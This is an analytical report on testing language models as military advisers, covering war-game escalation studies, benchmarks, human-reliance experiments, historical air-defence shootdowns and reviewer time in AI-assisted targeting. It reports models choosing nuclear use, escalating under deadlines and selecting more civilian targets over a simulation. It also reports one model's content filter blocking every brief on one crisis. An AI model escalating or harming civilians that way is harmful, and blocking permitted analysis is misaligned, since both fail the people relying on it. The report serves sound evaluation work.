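The rules explain part of this. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a side with enough territory won. None of the victory conditions depended on how many people would have died. Because the rules penalised the more restrained side, the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of what these models would advise a real president.

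In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The territory rule was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but the storylines differed as well as the deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a random "accident" built into the game escalated a lesser step it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Twenty-one games are too few to give precise rates for any model, but they show that someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises could have wrongly concluded that it was reliably restrained.

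### How the options and the wording change the advice

Multiple-choice tests lack the back-and-forth of a game, but they let researchers change one thing at a time. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They inserted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. They did not mark any answer as correct because they wanted to learn what each model tended to prefer.

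Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the only choices were force or no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and none did so for China, India or Russia. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two choices, but mostly chose a threat of force when the researchers added that as a middle option. A headquarters that asks a model only whether to strike or do nothing may therefore get a more aggressive answer than one that asks it to consider a range of options.

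*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, tested eight newer models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers created 9,514 prompts by varying the country receiving the advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure, and they ran each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those GLM answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

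Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, since countries have different forces and enemies, but that their test can't establish this. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight of its models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion.

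Models newer than those of 2024 are therefore still sensitive to wording and to the country involved. We can learn much less from rates of nuclear use, because they vary so much between tests. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in Rivera's simulations. In Payne's games between much stronger models, at least one side used them in almost every game, but models of about the same generation as Payne's rarely chose them in a questionnaire. The rules of the test probably explain more of this variation than the strength of the model does.

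### Comparing models with national security experts

A model's tendency to escalate is hard to judge without knowing what people would do in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams playing the same game, 80 times for each configuration.

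Over the two moves there were 21 possible actions. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed moderate differences. All three models chose to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

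The simulated teams were poor substitutes for real staffs. Their members rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no statistically significant difference to their choices. A commander who asked one of these models for the views of a cautious officer and a bold one might have received similar plans from both.

Human experts also escalated, so an aggressive answer from a model is not necessarily a machine fault. Among human teams that began with restraint, 65 per cent made an aggressive second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The difference between the human teams and GPT-4 is within the margin of uncertainty. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules.

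The models in this experiment are too old for their scores to matter now, but it is still useful to give people and models the same briefing and compare their choices one action at a time. A ministry could do this with its own officers and whichever model it plans to buy.

### How often the same question gets different advice

A headquarters normally asks a question once, so staff may not notice that asking again would have produced a different plan. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for free-text advice on a similar Taiwan crisis. They ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 answers in each.

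The researchers used software to score how much each pair of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, they altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in content, and all five models scored above that level.

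Part of the variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Lowering it made the answers more alike, but even at a temperature of zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning led to different advice. An officer can't solve the problem by turning the randomness off, because two officers will rarely phrase a question identically.

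The score doesn't measure how much a difference would matter to a commander. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, among the most inconsistent in the study, though both were fairly restrained and proposed talks through the United Nations. One recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the other recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons.

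Newer models are still inconsistent. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and at least four runs agreed on 67 per cent. With five options, five random answers would all match on only one prompt in 625, so the models were clearly not choosing at random. But the researchers shuffled the options between runs and used a temperature of 1. A headquarters that used a lower temperature would probably see more agreement, and it would need to measure how much.

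### Missing judgements and invented facts

The test closest to real staff work is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which covers mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. It tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on ten invented crises. For each crisis, the model received ten to twelve documents, some contradictory, and had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Experts had prepared 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs, such as keeping an order to protect civilians separate from a possible plan for regime change.

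Each requirement carries 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance, and specific mistakes cost 5 or 9. The score is

(points for requirements met − penalties for mistakes) ÷ all the points available.

Suppose a brief could earn 9, 5 and 2 points for meeting three requirements. If it misses the 5-point requirement and loses another 5 points for a mistake, it scores (11 − 5) ÷ 16, or about 0.38. Two briefs with the same omissions can therefore get different scores if one also presents a guess as a fact.

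The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.574. Models met 58 per cent of the requirements whose answer appeared in a single document, but only 33 per cent of those that depended on a judgement not stated in any document. They met just 31 per cent of the requirements to identify what the commander would need to know before deciding. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the listed mistakes but still averaged 3.1 per brief. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and four of five on another.

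The benchmark contains no briefs written by people, so these scores don't show that officers would do better. Experts also disagreed about the grading. When four planners judged whether briefs met the requirements, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model graded the full set of briefs, and including its verdicts with the planners' changed the figure only to 0.41. The automatic grader is therefore about as dependable as one more planner, so it can distinguish models whose scores are far apart but not those with similar scores.

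About 60 per cent of the failures to meet a requirement were plain omissions, and 1.6 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. The grader never saw the source documents, so the second figure is not a reliable measure of hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. If a model invented a road that none of the requirements mentioned, for example, the grader had no way to notice.

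Published hallucination rates vary for similar reasons. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o4-mini model gave wrong answers 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5-thinking-mini 26 per cent. The two models gave nearly the same share of correct answers, 24 and 22 per cent, and differed mainly because GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions. Both models are old, and neither had documents to consult, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would misreport an intelligence file. A hallucination rate means little unless it is reported with the type of question, the sources available and the share of questions the model declined.

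Military testers would have to count the factual claims in a sample of briefs and check each one against the documents. Even if only 1 per cent of claims are invented, a brief containing 80 claims has about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one invented claim (1 − 0.99^80), assuming that the errors are independent.

### Whether a model obeys legal and military limits

A model that can recite the law of war may still propose an unlawful strike, so testers need to examine both its answers about the law and the actions it proposes. Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and found what they call critical gaps. Such a test can disqualify a model that gets the rules wrong, but passing it doesn't establish that a model will apply them in the middle of a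 long planning session.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models in a simulated conflict. Every model chose some civilian targets, and the share rose as the simulation went on. A one-question test would have missed that increase, which supports testing models over sessions as long as the real ones. The rates may not apply to other models or scenarios.

Ordinary software can check some limits, such as a minimum distance from hospitals, both in tests and in use. Other questions, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, need expert judgement. For these, three military-law experts in *WARBENCH* (2026) turned legal principles into checklists, which a language model used to grade the answers. The checklists make the grading easier to inspect, but someone still has to compare a sample of the model's grades with lawyers' judgements.

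### Whether game results apply to a headquarters

The most common objection to this evidence is that games differ from war. Rivera's and Payne's models controlled governments directly, whereas a commander can reject an adviser's recommendation. Nobody dies in a game, the information is tidier than in war, and a model trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy may be playing the role the prompt suggests. These differences are good reasons not to treat an escalation rate from a game as a forecast, but weaker reasons to ignore a failure that appears in one, since a model that changes its advice because someone mentioned a deadline could do the same in a headquarters.

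Another objection is that most experiments used models as sold, while a ministry can instruct or tune its own. The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base strongly supports this objection, because GPT-4 made no nuclear strikes and GPT-4-Base made a great many, apparently because of their different training. But instructions can backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. GPT-4o did not, although it became less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon.

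Lamparth and colleagues also argue that tuning changes how likely a behaviour is but cannot guarantee that it will or won't occur. A supplier that says it has tuned away a problem should therefore have to show results from testing the tuned model with the instructions the headquarters will use.

### How to run a consistency test

A headquarters can test consistency itself with one scenario, 50 versions of it and a panel of officers.

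1. Write a realistic scenario that calls for a decision, such as how to respond when an armed drone crosses a ceasefire line.
2. Produce 50 versions that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the operation, the order of the paragraphs or the choice between equivalent words. Ask two officers to confirm that none of the changes would affect their advice.
3. Put each version to the model once, in a new session, with the settings it will have in use.
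4. Have officers sort the answers into distinct recommendations. Two answers belong together if they would lead to the same orders, however different their wording.
5. Give the scenario to a panel of officers who work alone, and sort their answers in the same way, without telling the sorters which answers came from people.
6. Change a fact that should matter, such as whether the drone has fired, and check that the advice changes.

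Invented results for the drone might look like this.

| Recommendation | Model, 50 answers | Officers, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 31 | 12 |
| Jam the drone | 11 | 5 |
| Shoot it down | 6 | 3 |
| Strike the launch site | 2 | 0 |

The model gave four distinct recommendations and the officers three, but a larger sample tends to contain more. If testers drew 20 of the model's answers at random, they would find 3.6 distinct recommendations on average. A further measure is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. With *N* answers in total and *n* for each recommendation, it is

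sum of *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*N* × (*N* − 1)).

This gives 44 per cent for the model and 42 per cent for the officers, so the model's advice varies about as much as theirs.

The similar spread is not very reassuring, because the officers' spread comes from disagreement between people, whereas the model is a single adviser giving different answers. Testers could make a fairer comparison by giving some officers a disguised version of the scenario a few weeks later and counting how many change their answers. If nearly all of them repeat their first answer, the model is much less consistent than a typical officer.

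The two recommendations to strike the launch site deserve more attention than the averages. The model might have a dangerous tendency, or the panel might have been too small to include an officer who would recommend the same. If 4 per cent of officers favoured the strike, there would be a 44 per cent chance that a panel of 20 included none of them. Testers should read the model's two answers and ask the panel whether a competent officer could defend them.

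Fifty versions are also too few to rule out advice that the model gives only rarely. If the model had never recommended a strike, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would recommend one less than about 6 per cent of the time in that scenario. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 versions. And the result covers only one kind of decision, so a headquarters needs to test many scenarios, including some with deadlines, before it can say much about the model in general.

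### The American search for an evaluation harness

Running such tests by hand on every new model would take too long. In March 2026 the United States announced a search for an evaluation harness and benchmarks. A harness is software that asks different models the same questions under the same conditions, then collects and scores the answers. A harness would be especially useful for a platform such as Maven, where a supplier can replace the language model without changing the interface.

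The visible progress since then has been in benchmarks that such a harness could run. The nuclear benchmark appeared in August and MA-Bench in October, and both have published scenarios. MA-Bench also has some of the safeguards a harness needs. Its creators fixed the requirements before testing, and the software checks that every model receives identical documents and records which version it used.

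Scale AI helped write both benchmarks and has also worked on language-model systems for the American military, so it has a commercial interest in which abilities the tests reward. Developers can also train future models on published scenarios and grading rules, which is why Jensen and colleagues kept most of their 2025 questions private. To limit both problems, a defence ministry could use the public benchmarks to shortlist models, then choose among them using scenarios that its own officers have written and no supplier has seen.

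## Testing the model together with its users

A model that performs well alone can still lead to bad decisions, because the commander's list of targets also depends on which errors people catch. In the example of 10,000 objects, the system produces 95 true and 99 false nominations a day. Suppose reviewers reject 80 per cent of the false nominations and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the true ones. About 18 per cent of the targets they approve are then false. If they start to defer to the system and reject only 40 per cent of the false nominations, that share rises to about 40 per cent, even though the model is unchanged.

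| Share of false nominations rejected | True nominations approved | False nominations approved | Share of approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 40% | 90 | 59 | 40% |
| 80% | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 95% | 90 | 5 | 5% |

A headquarters that wants 95 per cent of its approved targets to be valid therefore needs either a better model or reviewers who catch about 95 per cent of the false nominations. It can find out whether its reviewers catch that many only by running a trial with them.

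### How to measure reliance

Testers can sort every reviewed nomination by whether it was right and whether the reviewer accepted it. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the false nominations, the day's results look like this.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is right | Correct use: 90 | Under-reliance: 5 |
| Nomination is wrong | Over-reliance: 20 | Correct rejection: 79 |

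*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance in roughly this way. It distinguishes reliance, which is what people do, from trust, which is an attitude. An officer may distrust a system but follow it for lack of an alternative, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace a trial. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI. Their answers may help predict whether officers will welcome such a system, but not whether they will notice its mistakes. The behavioural evidence is limited too, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

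The rate at which people agree with the system is also a poor measure, because someone who would have reached the same answer alone isn't relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree:

reliance = probability that the final decision is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's.

If an analyst disagrees with the system 40 times and switches to its answer in 10 of those cases, reliance is 25 per cent. Testers also need to know how many of those 10 changes were improvements.

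This measure requires analysts to record their own answer before they see the system's, which may make them less likely to defer to it. Researchers have tried this step as a way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). A trial that includes it may therefore show less over-reliance than would occur in a headquarters where analysts see the system's answer from the start. Testers can address this by adding one group that sees the output immediately and another that works without the system. If 35 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second mark a certain water tanker as a launcher, the system probably accounts for the difference.

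Trials also need wrong recommendations that testers insert on purpose. A system that met the 95 per cent requirement would make only about five false nominations a day, too few to show how well people catch them. If people reject about 80 per cent of wrong nominations, testers need about 250 independent reviews of wrong nominations to estimate that rate to within 5 points. With 5 per cent of nominations wrong, as in real use, reviewers would have to go through about 5,000 nominations to see that many wrong ones.

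Errors planted among the nominations should be about as rare as real ones. Testers could save effort by making half the nominations wrong, but reviewers would soon notice and check more carefully than usual. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, and the best source is the model's own mistakes on the independent test set.

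The system in the example also misses five targets a day, so examining its nominations covers only half the problem. People commit an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. To measure these errors, testers can leave a few obvious launchers unmarked and record whether analysts find them.

Plans from a language model are harder to score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that conversation and complex written output complicate the usual measures. A staff may well accept most of a plan and rewrite the rest. Testers could plant a specific fault in the plan, such as a bridge too weak for tanks, and see whether anyone finds it before the orders go out.

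### Experiments on military decisions

In the largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, participants then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

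People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. This is plausible and a reason to be wary of short familiarisation courses, but changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

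In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment for *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

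But the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. When the AI disagreed with them in the easier rounds, they rejected correct advice 229 times and accepted wrong advice 20 times. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that cadets whose first answer was wrong kept it about four times in five when the AI offered the right one, an error that could let a missile through in air defence.

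*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers. Each watched 12 short clips of a person approaching friendly troops and decided whether to fire a remote weapon. Some clips had correct labels that imitated an AI's output, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels, correct or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right choice.

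The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could usually see whether the person held a rifle or a camera. A staff officer looking at a marker on a map has much less information to judge by, so the result probably doesn't apply to most command decisions. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

The experiments closest to real targeting are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a targeting decision-support system and tested its effects on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was especially clear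 when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to machines. But approving the software's targets less often than a human source's doesn't show that people rejected enough of them. If the software's targets were wrong more often than the officers', people could distrust the software and still approve too many of its targets.

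People may also take more care when researchers are watching. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) raised this objection, citing reports that Israeli operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and attributes Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

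Together, these results suggest that soldiers reject good advice no less readily than they accept bad advice, at least when the system is new to them. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how they would behave after six months with a system that had nearly always been right.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can make people's decisions worse even if it matches the model's real reasoning, which is hard to guarantee. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people judge reviews from two datasets as positive or negative and answer law-school admission questions from a third, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer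 whether it was right or wrong.

In the targeting example, suppose an explanation leads reviewers to accept all the true nominations and 30 per cent of the false ones, up from 20 per cent. They then approve about 5 more real targets and about 10 more harmless objects, so the share of the approved list that is wrong rises from 18 to 24 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed target would cause.

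Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that explanations help only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

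The two findings are compatible. A highlighted phrase shows a reader where the AI found support for its answer, but the reader still has to judge the answer. With a maze, anyone can trace the path and see whether it hits a wall. Similarly, a heat map over a truck probably makes an analyst more confident without giving them much to check. If the analyst instead sees the radio intercept behind the nomination, with its time and location, they can compare it with other evidence.

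The wording of an AI's output also affects how much people rely on it, especially with language models. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* cites studies in which people relied more on an AI that expressed confidence or used more humanlike language.

In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between the software and the human officers. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* says that explanatory features promoted more thoughtful evaluation. They may have, but Bansal's results show why a change in approvals does not prove it. A supplier that offers explanations should have to show, in a trial with planted errors, that reviewers reject more wrong nominations with the explanations than without them.

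### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

American air defence crews have made fatal mistakes both by accepting wrong output and by missing correct output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

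| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A missile of the kind that homes in on radars, heading for the battery | An incoming ballistic missile | A climbing aircraft with a civilian identification code |
| What the crew believed | They were under attack | A missile attack was under way | An Iranian fighter was descending towards the ship |
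| Time to decide | About one minute | Very short, as for any ballistic missile | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery also had no direct data link to its headquarters, so the crew had little independent evidence with which to question the display. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the two Patriot shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Human approval did not prevent some of the 2003 incidents; CSET notes that in those cases the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack.

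On the Vincennes, the time runs from when the captain first learned of a possible threat to the decision to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and its crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Crew members reported that the aircraft approaching the Vincennes was descending, although Aegis data showed it climbing.

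*What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct advice. CSET describes it a little differently, saying that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Training in when to trust Aegis would help a crew that had seen the correct altitude and disbelieved it, but a crew that had misread the altitude would need a clearer display.

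CSET compares how the Army manages automation in Patriot with how the Navy manages it in Aegis. The two systems offer similar options, from manual identification to automatic firing, but the services used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Critics said training relied on rote drills, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews further reason to trust it. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail. They could identify aircraft by hand even in automatic mode.

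The Navy's approach probably protects better against a false display, but distrust of equipment doesn't necessarily lead to restraint. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty, yet told crews that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct response did not come. A handful of accidents over decades is also too little evidence to rank the two services.

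The comparison shows that a trial's results depend on the organisation using the model as well as on the model itself. A ministry that tests a system with experienced analysts working in manual mode learns little about how new operators will perform when their orders make automatic mode the default. Testers should use the crews, training, default settings and rules that the unit will have in war, and should add a second emergency that competes for the crew's attention.

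### Fit instead of reliability

Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, would go further than testing people and software together. *From Reliability to Fit* argues that reliability is the wrong standard for systems that shape how a staff thinks. Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for classifiers, whose labels people can check, but not for plans and forecasts of enemy intent, which nobody can verify beforehand.

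He adds that a reliable system can weaken the people around it. Drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, he argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention and lose the skills they would need to take over. What matters, in his view, is whether the whole arrangement of people, models and procedures suits its environment. He proposes three things for commanders to assess in every decision cycle:

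- **Representational fit** is whether the system detects and presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly, without overloading people.
- **Inferential fit** is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action.
- **Adaptive fit** is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback leads the staff to revise its view.

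The claim about dangerous reliability needs qualifying, because a more reliable system can let fewer errors through even when its reviewers are complacent. The original system makes 99 false nominations a day and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so about 20 get through. If an improved system makes 5 a day and its complacent reviewers catch 40 per cent, 3 get through. Even if they caught none, only 5 would get through. The danger is that on a day when it snows, the improved system may make 99 false nominations again while its reviewers are still complacent, in which case about 59 would get through.

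A more serious problem is that Pfaff sets no pass mark. A supplier whose product failed a reliability test could claim that it fits, and a tester would have no agreed way to prove otherwise. Plausibility is also a risky criterion for language models, because they can write a plausible account of almost anything. A deceptive enemy, too, tries to make a false explanation the most plausible. Pfaff compares a successful command to a predator that needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard may suit a choice between two reconnaissance plans, but not an attack on a building that might be a hospital.

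His method also depends on feedback over many decisions. A logistics staff gets that feedback every day, but a nuclear crisis may allow only one decision.

Reliability is also a broader idea than Pfaff assumes. It means performing as required under given conditions, and a ministry could set such a requirement for the staff and the software together. For example, it could require that no more than 5 per cent of approved targets be wrong, or that the staff notice a planted fault before issuing orders. Much of Pfaff's argument then becomes a sound case for testing the staff and the software together.

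Adaptive fit is the most useful of his three ideas because testers can measure part of it. They could reveal halfway through an exercise that the enemy's reserve is not where the plan assumed, then time how long staffs with and without the software take to change course. An opaque model could pass such a test, but a staff that can't tell why the model expects an attack from the north may be slow to see which new fact should change that forecast.

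Shereshevsky describes another effect that error rates would not measure. Intelligence officers might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while software might find fifty in a day. Even if every target is valid and every reviewer careful, armed forces may destroy far more than before because a shortage of targets no longer limits them. He presents this as a theoretical argument. Testers could begin to examine it by giving the same scenario to staffs with and without the software and counting how many strikes each proposes.

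## Checking a recommendation when time is short

Trials show how many errors reviewers catch when they have time to look, but in a war they may have only minutes or seconds. Critics argue that someone who approves an opaque model's advice that quickly isn't really deciding anything. Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, so the members probably heard more of the critics' case than of the Pentagon's.

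### Why approval might be only a formality

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The commander answers for the decision.
2. To answer for it, the commander needs grounds for accepting the advice.
3. An opaque model's output offers no grounds that anyone can examine in the time available.
4. Therefore, the commander's approval is only a formality.

Few people dispute the first premise, that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must have the final say on targeting (Defense Daily, *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*). A Senate committee has adopted a measure intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).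 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law of war requires people, not software, to judge whether an attack is lawful.

The second premise also has legal support. The ICRC commissioned the study *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, and says in its comments on the study that a commander who relies on a single system's output to judge whether a target is lawful is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information. Official policies are vaguer. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares their wording. The United States requires appropriate levels of human judgement, Britain "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum time, so an officer could claim to comply whether the check took 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

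Holland Michel's study explains why the third premise seems plausible. In an older headquarters, one analyst might identify a vehicle, another might match it with intercepted radio signals, and a third might choose a weapon. Each of them could object. If one program does all three jobs, the reviewer sees a single proposal and can only accept or reject it based on whether they trust the system.

But "grounds" can mean either the model's own reasons for its output or any evidence that the output is right. Reviewers of an opaque model can't see its reasons, but they may still find other evidence, so the argument depends on whether they can get enough of it in time.

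### How long reviewers have

Four reviewers on 12-hour shifts work a combined 48 hours a day, or 2,880 minutes. If they split the 194 daily nominations from the earlier example, they have about 15 minutes for each. With 1,000 nominations, they have less than 3 minutes for each.

| Nominations a day | Time for each, with four reviewers | Reviewers needed for 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 194 | 15 minutes | 4 |
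| 342 | 8 minutes | 7 |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 21 |
| 5,000 | 35 seconds | 104 |

These figures are generous because they assume that nobody eats, takes a break or briefs the next shift. If these activities take up a fifth of each shift, the 15 minutes become 12. Nominations also tend to arrive in bursts. If half of the 194 arrived within four hours, while two reviewers were on duty, each nomination would get about 5 minutes. If a headquarters wants two people to check each nomination separately, all the times in the table are halved.

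The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that an operator who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. This is a fair criticism for a single operator, who would have 43 seconds for each recommendation in a 12-hour shift. A headquarters with 21 reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each. Review time therefore depends on staffing as well as software speed, and the best-known claim for Maven is that it lets a much smaller staff do the same work.

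### The pace of targeting in Iran and Gaza

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the same period, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

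The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* for a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day. That figure probably counts targets the system can process, since 5,000 strikes in one day would be more than a third of the campaign's total.

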